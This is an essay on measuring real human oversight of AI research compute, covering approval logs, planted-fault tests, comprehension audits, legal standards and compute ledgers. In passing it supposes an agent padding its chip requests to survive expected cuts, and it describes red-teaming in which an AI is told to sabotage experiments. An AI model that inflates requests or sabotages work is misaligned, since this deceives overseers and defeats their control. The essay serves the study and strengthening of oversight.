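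The same could happen with compute if a law required a person to sign off every training run above 10^26 operations. A developer could point to a full set of signatures as evidence of human control, even if each signer had only 72 seconds to decide. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show, with evidence, that people can oversee it as intended, but he does not conclude that governments should remove people from these decisions. The public could then review the agency's case. A developer could meet a similar requirement by testing whether its approvers catch known faults in proposals.

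Anthropic also opposes rules requiring people to approve every action, arguing that they would add friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic sells agents, so it would benefit from having fewer such rules. The data on fatigue still support its argument, but they do not support having no rules at all.

The reviewer can become what *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for an accident and so protects the technological system, despite having had little control over how it behaved. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, after which public accounts focused more on the operators' errors than on the design of the systems they were operating.

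Records that name a person for every action could lead people to blame that person for problems others helped cause. Every log entry for the 400 experiments would name the researcher whose agent submitted them, and would also include her delegation to the agent if the company used tokens. If the agent wasted $390,000, the records would trace the waste to her without showing that her manager had told everyone to run more agents, or that the approval screen left out the number of chips.

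The idea can also excuse too much. An approver who had the time, the information and the right to refuse did have control, and the record should name her as responsible for the decision. Readers can tell her apart from an approver who lacked these only if the records describe the conditions of the approval, such as how many requests the approver faced that day and what she saw.

### Does accountability make people check?

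A named approver may examine a proposal more closely because she expects to answer for it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested this with professional pilots in *Automation Bias, Accountability, and Verification Behaviors*. Telling pilots that they would be accountable made no clear difference. But pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. These pilots may already have been more conscientious, so the result does not show that an employer can make people feel accountable.

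In a later experiment with students, reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick did find that participants made fewer errors from relying on the automation when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

Money has a weaker effect. In some of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. When they reminded participants of this before every question, participants asked the AI for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, answered 16% correctly instead of 11%, and declined to answer 8% instead of 2%. Participants with the same payments but no AI declined 41%. Larger penalties might do more, but approvers who see an agent's recommendation may still send back far fewer proposals than if they had to work out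 an answer themselves.

Holding reviewers accountable also doesn't give them more time. If a research lead with 400 requests a day spends ten minutes on each, she will clear 48 in an eight-hour day and leave 352 waiting, and a company that grades her on speed will soon notice. To get the benefit that Skitka and colleagues found, the company would have to judge her on the accuracy of her decisions and send her few enough requests that she has time to decide accurately.

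## How can informed approval be told from a rubber stamp?

A company that wants to judge a research lead on the accuracy of her decisions has to know which requests she examined. The easiest figure to collect is her approval rate, but it reveals very little. Suppose that a share f of the requests she receives are bad, that she examines each request with probability a, and that she catches a bad one with probability d if she examines it. If she never refuses a good request, then

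approval rate = 1 − a·f·d

If 2% of requests are bad and examination catches 90% of the bad ones, a lead who examines every request approves 98.2% of them, compared with 100% for a lead who examines none. But a careless lead who examines only one request in ten also approves 98.2% if 20% of the requests she receives are bad. Careful and careless approval are even harder to tell apart when there are few requests. A director who carefully examines 20 large runs a year, of which 2% are bad on average, has a 70% chance of refusing none of them.

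### The surveillance court's approval rate

Americans have argued for years about the approval rate of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on government requests to wiretap or search people for foreign intelligence. The court works in secret and usually hears only the government's side. *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, an essay in the Stanford Law Review, reports that its judges had denied eleven applications and granted the rest, a rate of 99.97%. Many journalists, scholars and members of Congress took this as proof of a rubber stamp. So did a blog post, Outside the Beltway's *Charting 33 Years' of FISA Reports to Congress*, which counted 12 denials among 21,914 applications from 2000 to 2012, with about 2% modified. (Counts of the denials differ slightly.)

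Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, replied by describing the court's review in his *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* and an earlier letter he enclosed. The government normally submits a draft application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the draft, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge. The staff then tell the government how the judge is inclined to rule. The government can add information, narrow the request, ask for a hearing or drop the request. The annual statistics count only final applications, so they leave out the requests the government dropped and the changes it made at this stage.

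When the court began to count such changes, it found that its questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters between July and September 2013. Judge Boasberg, who also served on the court, later put the share at about 20%, according to Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*. He said judges ask, for example, how the government knows that the target, and not his wife, will use a particular computer.

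The exchange of drafts lowers f, the share of bad requests among final applications, so even a strict court would refuse few of them. The 24.4% is therefore much better evidence of examination than the approval rate. But Walton acknowledged that it can be a judgment call whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it. The court also did the counting while defending itself against criticism. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *FISA Court* (2013) noted that the same letter could support the charge that the court works too closely with the government. A judge who helps to repair an application may become less willing to refuse it.

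The reported number of refusals depends on which office counts them. For 2017, the Justice Department reported 1,349 final applications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), of which it withdrew two and the court denied none, as quoted in emptywheel's *Contrary to reports we cannot say FISC rejected a record number* (2018). The federal courts' administrative office, which evidently counted different things, reported 26 full denials and 50 partial ones for the same year, according to The Washington Times (2018).

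The surveillance court's approval rate of 99.97% is practically the same as that of ordinary criminal courts, which refused only five of 13,593 wiretap applications from 2008 to 2012 and so approved 99.96%. Defenders of the surveillance court also cite this comparison, and Lawfare, a website on national security law, argued that it makes the court look tough. Neither rate shows how carefully the judges read the applications.

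A research lead who spends a week commenting on drafts of a request before signing the final version may have the same 100% approval rate as one who signs without reading. If the company keeps the drafts, an auditor can see what she changed. But an agent that expects cuts could ask for 1,600 chips when it needs 800. If she then cut the request to 800, the log would show that she halved it, even though the agent still got all the chips it needed.

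### Time spent and faults found later

The time an approver spends on a request is good evidence only when it is very short. A 1,200-word proposal takes about five minutes to read, so someone who approves it 20 seconds after opening it did not read it then, although she may have discussed it thoroughly the day before. Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each insurance claim, which is too little time to examine one. An hour, however, may only mean that the approver left the request open while she went to lunch. If a company starts to reward long review times, approvers will leave more requests open without reading them.

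Refusals become more informative when a company combines them with faults that it discovers after approval:

catch rate = bad requests refused ÷ (bad requests refused + bad requests approved and later discovered)

If every fault eventually comes to light, the measured catch rate equals a·d, whatever the share of bad requests, where a is the share of requests the lead examines and d is the share of bad requests she catches among those she examines. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are bad. A lead who examines all 1,000 refuses 18 of the bad ones and misses two, a catch rate of 90%. If she examines only half, she refuses nine and misses 11, a catch rate of 45%. But many faults in research never come to light. If the company discovers only two of the 11 she missed, her catch rate appears to be nine out of 11, or 82%.

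Chan and colleagues propose a similar exercise, in which a company looks back at defects to see how much human and automated review each had received. They would also track, by severity, the rate of defects and the time taken to find them. They acknowledge that such figures arrive late. For a training run, the delay could be months.

A copy of exactly what the approver was shown can help explain why she missed a fault. If the screen left out the number of chips, she could not have made an informed decision about the scale of the run, however long she spent on the review. An auditor could also show the same screen to another qualified researcher who doesn't know the outcome. If that researcher misses the fault too, the company should probably fix the screen before it blames the approver. The copy proves only that the information was available to her, not that she read it.

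### Planting faulty requests

A company can test its approvers without waiting for real faults by planting deliberately bad requests among the real ones, as Anthropic did with its testers' permission prompts. Because every planted request is bad, the share an approver refuses directly estimates a·d.

Ten requests with planted faults are enough for a rough test. If passing requires catching at least eight, an approver who catches 90% of such faults will pass 93% of the time, while one who catches half will pass about 5% of the time. A lead who reviews three experiments a day handles about 190 in a quarter, so the ten planted requests would make up about 5% of her reviews.

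The result of a test with planted faults depends heavily on which faults are chosen. A lead who catches an obvious one, such as a request for a million chips, may still miss a subtle error in the training data, and testers can plant only faults they have thought of. Approvers may learn to recognise the tests, or resent them, though knowing that tests exist might make them read more carefully. The company also needs a reliable way to stop a planted job that someone approves, or the test will waste chip time.

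Chan and colleagues suggest a related test called oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI system to undermine research, for instance by sabotaging experiments, and checks whether its oversight would catch this. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the proposal deals mainly with automated oversight and less with what the people involved understand.

### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, in which independent experts question researchers about work they are responsible for, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. An audit covers a "contribution", such as a completed experiment or a change to a training method, which may include hundreds of simultaneous agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is responsible for all of it, so the 400 experiments that an agent designed for one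 researcher could count as a single contribution.

An audit would proceed as follows:

1. The auditors, who know the field as well as the researchers do, learn how the company works. They follow code changes, experiments, compute allocation and approaching approval decisions.
2. They select a contribution at random, because it is important, or because something suggests that people are paying less attention. They study its code, results and history without telling the team.
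3. They call a meeting at short notice, so that the team has little time to cram. The company chooses who attends, but the auditors can require others to come.
4. For up to about 90 minutes, they ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail. The team may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or produce answers.
5. They grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. The team can appeal to a review board.

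At least one person must be able to explain each important part of the design, the code and the research process in depth. The team must know the findings and their analysis well. Nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows. The auditors assess what people understood when they approved the work, so answers based on later study do not count.

After a failure, the team would pause development, and the company could not release anything that depends on the work, even internally, until the team fixed the gap. The whole unit would lose its authority to release systems after repeated failures. Individuals would face no punishment, which should reduce the temptation to cheat.

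An invented example shows why the auditors need to ask follow-up questions. A team has built software that runs many training experiments and automatically passes the best model to other teams. The team lead describes it well, but when asked what happens to a run that stops early, he says the software excludes it. The code instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a broken run could be selected, and nobody present knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, although colleagues had reviewed every change to the code at normal speed. In a second invented example, an engineer cannot explain an odd result but passes because he knows what he left unresolved and why. His reasoning is partly wrong, but this doesn't fail him because the audit tests understanding rather than scientific judgment.

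The number of audits a company needs follows from the same formula as the random inspection of chips, with failing contributions in place of chips used for a forbidden run. Bodkin and colleagues calculate these sample sizes:

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

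Seventeen audits a quarter is a modest number for a company with thousands of staff, but the table's figures hold only if auditors always recognise a failure. If they recognised only 70% of failures, they would need 24 audits to reach 99% in the bottom row. Even if 16% of contributions would fail, 17 audits would find no failures about one time in 20, so a clean result doesn't prove that failures are rare.

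No company has tried the method. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, taking about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. That is about 45 auditor-hours for each audit, far too many to check every experiment. They also concede that if auditors found few gaps in the pilot, they could not tell whether the staff was well informed or the test was weak. The audit is also limited as evidence of who directs compute, because it examines the team that did the work. The executive who released the chips might never attend, and a team can understand a project that an agent chose for it.

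### Fewer comments per line of code

Auditors would also watch for signs of falling attention when choosing what to audit. Bodkin and colleagues measured one such sign in public code. They studied 224 organisations that develop AI software on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and compared early 2024 with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. A programmer there submits a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the project. The study covered 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter.

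| | Early 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by another person, no detected AI use | About 78% | 79% |
| Reviewed by another person, detected AI use | None detected | 71% |
| Reviewed by another person, high-volume accounts | About 50% | 20% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, no detected AI use | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, detected AI use | None detected | 1.4 |

Bodkin and colleagues define the high-volume accounts by volume alone, as the 42 accounts that merged at least 300 changes in one of the quarters studied, so some may not use AI. These accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%, so the changes that people review least are becoming more common. Their review rate fell less among projects that were active throughout, where it was about 44% in June 2026. The gap between changes with and without detected AI use also disappears when the averages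 give more weight to projects with more contributors.

Comments per line fell by more than half between early 2024 and June 2026, partly because changes got longer. Based on the study's totals, the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 366 lines to 603. Comments per reviewed change still fell by a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.10.

The figures do not establish whether reviewers understand less. A reviewer can read a change carefully and have no comments, and automated reviewers may now catch small errors before people see them. The detection methods also miss much AI use, so some changes in the "no detected AI" group probably came from AI too. Leading AI companies may behave differently from public projects. Bodkin and colleagues treat the figures only as a reason to look more closely, and warn that good figures do not prove reviewers understand what they approve.

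### Legal tests of human involvement

European courts and regulators have faced the same problem with decisions about individuals. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

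Under European guidance, a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies a machine's output without any real influence on the result. An employer or bank therefore can't avoid the article by having someone click "confirm". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. If the court had agreed, SCHUFA could have refused to explain the score on the grounds that it had made no decision,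 and the bank could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at real rather than formal authority. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out that the ruling relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. A similar finding about an AI agent would be that a research lead accepts nearly everything it proposes. That approval rate may be high because the agent's proposals are good, so an auditor would also need to know what the lead does with bad ones.

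In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts without properly informing the drivers or providing adequate human review, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber said it would appeal.

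Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The minister can define this further by regulation. The provision came fully into force in February 2026. The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is not solely automated if a person merely had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Rubber-stamp approval would pass that test because the approver could have refused.

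The British data protection regulator, the ICO, explains the stricter wording in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
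- take account of the relevant data and factors.

She should do this for every decision, not just in occasional spot checks, and the organisation should record how she was involved. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently. According to *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the regulator's guidance was still forthcoming in November.

These laws protect individuals and do not cover the decision to start a training run, but the criteria transfer fairly well. The ICO does not count designing an automated system as involvement in its later decisions. By that standard, a director who lets an agent launch any experiment has not taken part in choosing the experiments. But if a shop decides which payment cards to accept and software applies the rule, the ICO regards the decision as the shop's. The researcher who gave her agent a table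 of 400 settings is in the shop's position, unlike the one who wrote a single sentence.

When a research lead oversees hundreds of trivial experiments, examining the plan and the compute limit makes more sense than examining each experiment. Examining every decision makes sense when each one could cause someone to lose a home or a job.

### What an approval record should contain

Most approval logs hold only a name, a time and the word "approved", which is too little for any of these tests. The table shows what a fuller record might contain for the ten large jobs in the earlier example, where the researcher dropped two and changed another before they ran. The table's other details are invented.

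| Field | Example | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Request number and linked jobs | One request, ten jobs of 800 chips for a day | Which workloads the approval covers |
| Proposer and approver | The agent, the researcher | Whether a person or software made the proposal |
| Every version of the proposal | Ten jobs, then eight, one of them changed | What changed before approval, and who asked for it |
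| Copy of what she saw | Summary, settings, 192,000 chip-hours | Whether she had the relevant facts |
| Times opened and decided, other requests that day | 10:05 to 10:50, three others | Whether she had time to read it |
| Power to refuse | Could refuse without her manager's consent | Whether her approval was a real choice |
| Decision and reason | Two jobs repeated last month's work | Whether she understood the proposal |
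| Planted request? | No, revealed after the decision | Her catch rate on known faults |
| Faults found later | One job used the wrong data | What she missed |
| Audit result | None yet | Whether she could explain the work |

The record has to include refused and withdrawn requests as well as approved ones, or it will repeat the flaw in the surveillance court's annual statistics. The court keeps its staff's written analysis and the judge's notes for each application, so that the next judge can read them if the government asks for a renewal. Similar records would help a research lead who takes over a project.

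Software can fill in most of the fields automatically. The approver has to write only the reason herself, which would take a minute or two. That is reasonable for eight jobs that cost $307,000 together, but not for a $16 experiment. An agent could draft even the reason, so an auditor would sometimes need to ask her about it. Someone else has to control the planted requests and enter later faults, since the approver has an interest in both. An independent timestamp would make it harder for the company to rewrite the record after something goes wrong.

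## Could these records be combined into a measure of human direction?

An approval record describes one decision. To judge how far people direct a company's compute overall, someone has to decide what counts as human direction and then add up the records of all the company's workloads. Depending on that definition, the same records can give a human share of a third, a half or 100%.

### Three metrics from Chan and colleagues

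The nearest thing to such a measure is a set of 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed in March 2026 to track how far companies have automated AI research and how this affects oversight. They advise using the metrics together, since no single one tracks automation perfectly. Three of the metrics bear directly on who directs compute. The ratings are from Chan and colleagues. Sensitivity means how much a company might reveal by sharing the data.

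| Metric | What a company would record | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run or dividing compute among teams | Low to moderate | High |
| Distribution of compute | Operations used for each activity, from training to serving customers | Moderate to high | High |
| AI permission lists | What AI systems may do, and how much human approval each action needs | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

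For the metric on decisions, the company would survey the people involved, asking whether AI supplied the options, analysed the data, drafted the memo, flagged a risk that changed the decision, or made a recommendation that they adopted with little change. They would also rate how crucial AI's part was and describe how they oversaw it. The company could add these questions to its existing sign-off for training runs, but it would first have to define which decisions count as high-stakes. The answers would be subjective, and researchers may have reputational reasons to understate AI's role.

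The distribution of compute is easier to collect because AI companies already track their compute use closely to control costs. The main work is sorting that use into categories. If a growing share went to running the company's own models for its own staff, that would suggest agents were doing more of the research, but it would not show who had told them what to do.

Permission lists should also be fairly easy to get, since a company that uses agents has to decide what they may do, including whether they may start a training run without review. But Chan and colleagues warn that documented permissions may not match practice. A company might grant exceptions freely, or "human approval could be perfunctory".

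None of these metrics links a decision to the compute it authorized. Even if a company truthfully reported that people made every high-stakes decision and that research used half its compute, a reader could not tell how much of the research those decisions covered.

### A ledger of 6 × 10^26 operations

A ledger of workloads would supply that link. Dean and Larsen designed most of one in November 2026 to verify that companies were slowing AI development. The entry for a research job would list its owner, chips, running time, code and data. It would also identify the agent that started the job and any jobs or agents that the job started. The entry has no field for an approver, which a measure of human direction would need.

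Suppose a developer's ledger for three months adds up to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, as follows:

- Researchers planned a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and their director examined the plan before they started it.
- AI agents started 1,000 experiments of 10^23 FLOP each. A research lead approved the whole batch with one click and did not open the proposals.
- Jobs that served customers used 3 × 10^26 FLOP under a standing budget set by executives.

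The human share is then

human share = sum of (compute × h) ÷ total compute

where h is 1 for a workload that meets the chosen standard and 0 for one that does not.

| Workloads | FLOP | A named person approved them | A person examined them | They followed a policy that people set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Experiments | 1 × 10^26 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Serving customers | 3 × 10^26 | No | No | Yes |
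| Human share | | 50% | 33% | 100% |

The 50% figure holds only if a click counts as a decision and a standing budget does not, although executives sign the budget too. Assuming 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, that one click authorised about 69 million chip-hours, worth $139 million.

The 33% figure depends on an auditor being able to tell whether someone examined a request or only glanced at it. It counts the whole training run as examined, although agents may have chosen many of its settings, and it leaves out the executives' work on the serving budget, even if they spent weeks on it.

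Getting to 100% requires assuming that the people who set the policy understood it and that the software followed it. Almost any company with a board and an annual budget could claim this figure, so on its own it is very weak evidence of human direction.

The value of h can also lie between 0 and 1. Another lead might review the experiments one by one and refuse 40% of the faulty requests her company planted among them. Unless she refuses at random, she must be examining at least 40% of the requests, which would raise the examined share from 33% to at least 40%.

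All these shares also depend on the total. If the company left out serving, it could report that people had examined 67% of its compute. If its customers doubled their use, the examined share of the full ledger would fall to 22% without any change in how people supervised research. A company should therefore publish a figure for each category as well as the total. Serving also needs its own category because customers choose what to ask the models, while the company chooses which models to offer and how many chips to give them.

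### Counting jobs or weighting by compute

If the serving software runs as 20 long jobs, the ledger contains 1,021 jobs. The share of jobs with a named approver is 98%, and the examined share is 0.1%. If engineers then packed the experiments into ten jobs of 100 experiments each, there would be only 31 jobs. The share with a named approver would fall to 35% and the examined share would rise to 3%, though nobody had decided anything differently. Weighting by compute gives shares of 50% and 33%, respectively, in both cases.

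On clusters devoted to AI, as in Google's 2019 records, a small share of jobs used most of the chip time. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes two such clusters. Pretraining, the main phase of training, accounted for 3.2% of jobs and 94.0% of chip time on one, and 0.9% of jobs and 69.5% of chip time on the other. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a cluster where a Japanese project trained medical language models. Single-machine jobs made up 76.9% of jobs but used 1.8% of chip time, while the 3.3% of jobs that ran on 17 or more machines used 73.3%.

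On the Japanese cluster, jobs that users cancelled took up 73.5% of chip time. *SAKURAONE* explains that researchers often set a high limit on the length of a run, watch its progress and stop it when it no longer improves. If that is right, people deliberately ended most of the large workloads, which is good evidence of monitoring. An agent could monitor and cancel the same jobs, so a ledger should also record who or what stopped each one.

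The measure also depends on whether compute is counted in chip-hours or operations. The largest jobs on that cluster kept their chips busy almost all the time, while the typical job on one or two machines kept them busy only about a fifth of the time. Counting chip-hours therefore gives small jobs more weight than counting operations does. Chip-hours can also include idle chips, which accounted for 7% of compute in Dean and Larsen's example of a disclosure.

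Weighting by compute has a weakness, because a small job can determine what a large one does. For example, if one of the agents' experiments settled the design of the training run, a workload of 10^23 FLOP determined the design of one 2,000 times its size. Compute is still the better weight for measuring who released the chips for use. To find out whose ideas the workloads were used to test, a company would need something like Chan and colleagues' survey of decisions.

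### A person behind every large run

Some people would accept only the 33%, because they think a large decision needs a person who has understood it and could have refused. This demand is practical because a few jobs use most of a company's chips, and the company can examine those even though it can hardly examine every job. The run in the ledger cost about $278 million, so a week of an expert's time would add very little to the cost. Someone who has examined a run can also explain it afterwards and answer for it.

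The approver could be outside the company. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) discusses approval before training runs as one way to slow AI development, but points out that it would work only if no compute escaped verification.

This position would gain support if people who reviewed large runs caught serious faults that spending limits and automated checks had missed. Researchers could test this within months by planting faults. The position would lose support if reviewers caught no more than the software did, or if the most important decisions were made in small experiments. There is some reason to expect the latter, since final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. A rule for those runs alone would therefore leave most research unexamined.

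### Goals, budgets and limits

Others would say that the executives direct all 6 × 10^26 operations, just as a board directs a factory without approving each shift. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes a similar general argument and offers a framework for how humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. OpenAI uses "direction" in a similar way when it defines its automated research intern as a system that handles clearly specified research tasks "under human direction", including some that would otherwise take a skilled researcher several days. On this view, a person who sets the task and judges the result has directed the work, even if she saw none of the steps in between.

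People who approve hundreds of requests stop reading them, so setting one carefully considered limit that software enforces may give them more control than approving each request.

A limit directs how agents use compute only if it prevents something they would otherwise do. If agents may use 10^27 FLOP for experiments and have never used more than 10^26, the budget has not yet affected what they do. An auditor could check how often the scheduler refused a job because of a limit, and whether chip use changed after people changed a policy, as it did when OpenAI restricted its Astra models.

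A quick further test would be to ask the executives, before they see the ledger, how much compute went to experiments and what they were for. If they guess 9 × 10^25 and can name the main lines of research, their policy is probably working as they intended. Executives who guess 10^25 and cannot say what the agents were studying have set a ceiling and left the direction to others. It would also help to know who drafted the policy, since an agent may have written the budget that the executives signed.

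### The power to change the outcome

The hardest objection to both positions is that a person can examine a decision closely and still have no real choice. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how this could happen as automation speeds up commerce. Nobody wants to surrender authority, but managers hand decisions to AI systems because a company that refuses immediately falls behind. Companies then need more AI just to keep up with the operations that AI already runs.

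The ledger may record that the director spent a month on the training run. But if the company would have replaced her for refusing and started the same run three weeks later, her work had almost no effect on what the chips did. That company could still have 100% in all three columns of the table.

Anthropic expects that its published figures, which include its compute allocation, would shift if AI companies coordinated to slow down. This is a little evidence that competition shapes how companies use compute, since at least part of Anthropic's present allocation seems to depend on what its rivals are doing. But people run those rivals too, and competition limited what companies could do long before AI. Competitive pressure therefore doesn't show that software has taken over the choice, even though it means no single company is free to choose.

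*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) proposes tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. Records of who starts and approves large computing workloads could supply part of both figures. Neither figure would show whether the people making the remaining decisions could have decided differently.

Assessing the objection requires looking at what happened after people refused runs. The objection would look strong if refused runs usually went ahead a few weeks later with little change, or if companies made the same choices whoever was in charge. It would look weaker if companies in the same market made clearly different choices, accepted the cost and survived. OpenAI's restriction of Astra gives some support to each side, because people changed which models the chips worked on but total use fell by only about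 2%.

This last standard is closest to what people care about, but it is the hardest to test with a ledger. A company might face only a few real tests of it in a year. The most useful routine measure would probably combine the share of large workloads that were examined with evidence that the limits on smaller ones actually restrict them. The company would also keep a list of refused and stopped runs and record what became of each. The share of workloads with a named approver adds the least, because it is the easiest to raise.

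No version of the measure shows how many people direct the workloads. A company would score 100% even if a single executive carefully examined every workload. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale of human agency from 0 to 1 and acknowledges that the scale does not specify how influence is distributed among people.

### How a company could raise its score

Such figures have few consequences so far. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which its published metrics would trigger limits, and that Chan and colleagues do not offer a clear cut-off either. If a law set a cut-off, companies would have a reason to improve their figures in whatever way was easiest.

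If the law counted named approvals, an executive could raise the developer's score from 50% to 100% by clicking to approve the serving budget once a week. A law that counted examined approvals would be harder to satisfy, but the developer could still get around it by changing what it calls a workload. Suppose people must examine any job above 10^25 FLOP, while smaller jobs count as directed if they stay within a budget. The developer could then divide its training run into 25 stages of 8 × 10^24 FLOP each, and nobody would have to examine any of them.

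The company could raise the examined share from 33% to 50% by describing the training run and the 1,000 experiments as one project of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, because the director examined the project's plan. An auditor would need a rule that doesn't depend on the company's labels, such as treating jobs as one workload only if they train the same parameters. The pointers between jobs in Dean and Larsen's log would help the auditor apply this rule.

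Leaving compute out of the ledger is an even simpler way to inflate the examined share. If the developer also had a private cluster on which agents used 2 × 10^26 FLOP for experiments that nobody examined, the true examined share would be 25%, but the ledger would show 33%. Lifland argues that auditors must therefore verify both that the compute they can see was used as the company says and that there is no other compute. Dean and Larsen also worry about work that a company outsources to others who use their own chips.

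Suppliers' invoices offer a partial check on the total. At 40% utilisation, 6 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 417 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s. If the invoices show 556 million, the missing 139 million are enough for the hidden experiments, but the company could explain the whole gap by claiming that its utilisation was only 30%. It could not do this if its ledger listed chip-hours for every job, including idle time, instead of only operations, because those hours would have to match the invoices directly. For chips the company owns, there may be no such invoices, and an auditor would have to start from purchase records and inspections of data centres.

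Inconsistent categories can distort the figures even when everybody is honest. For example, one company might record a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning as training, while another might record them as internal inference. Anthropic admits that the line between work where AI collaborates and work that AI leads is subjective, according to *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. Anthropic also accepts that comparing laboratories would require common methods and outside verification.

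In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced a similar problem in deciding which compute makes AI more capable. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities, and they would rather include harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. A measure of human direction could similarly count a workload as unexamined unless the company can show otherwise. That would understate human direction at a company with poor records, but it would also give it a reason to keep better ones.

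The rules could also discourage useful work. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for standards of this kind. They are meant to prevent strategic gaming, allow consistent use across companies and avoid penalising responsible risk reduction. A measure of human direction could easily penalise risk reduction. If the developer let agents run another 5 × 10^25 FLOP of safety tests, its examined share would fall from 33% to 31%. A company close to a legal minimum might skip the tests. Reporting safety tests separately would remove that incentive, but the company might then be tempted to label other experiments as safety tests.

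### Who should hold the ledger?

The company already has the records and can interpret them, so it could use them to find out which teams have stopped reading what they approve. But Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest that independent organisations corroborate the figures, or collect some of the data themselves with standard methods.

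An outside auditor could read individual entries and publish only the totals. Dean and Larsen imagine a disclosure every two weeks, with an estimate of its error rate and short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects, sampled in proportion to their compute from research that does not make AI more capable. To measure human direction, an auditor would do better to sample each category separately. If 30 draws were made from the whole ledger in proportion to compute, about ten would pick the same training run and only five would pick experiments, where careless approval is most likely.

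Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but they argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would be 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in the ledger, or 360 of the experiments. They want companies to publish through a channel that carries penalties for false statements, starting with the safety framework that California requires and later using financial disclosures or direct regulation. An auditor whom the company pays and can replace may be slow to report a problem, so the penalties should probably cover auditors too.

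A government could require companies to report, then compare them. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting, possibly as totals for the whole industry. They consider AI use in high-stakes decisions and the distribution of compute promising candidates for reporting. Totals protect trade secrets but can hide the company that most needs attention. If four companies examine 60% of their compute and a fifth of the same size examines 10%, the industry average is still 50%. Totals also fail to protect those secrets if only two companies report, because each can subtract its own figures from the total to learn the other's.

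Opinions differ on how much secrecy is necessary. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that commercial and geopolitical concerns about sharing technical information are manageable, and cites OpenAI's publication of GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in 2020. Chan and colleagues rate compute data and decision records as highly sensitive. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the case for openness is strongest for industry-wide technical metrics, while a decision record could reveal one company's strategy. The shares in the ledger fall between the two in sensitivity. A company could publish that people examined 33% of its compute without disclosing what any experiment was about.

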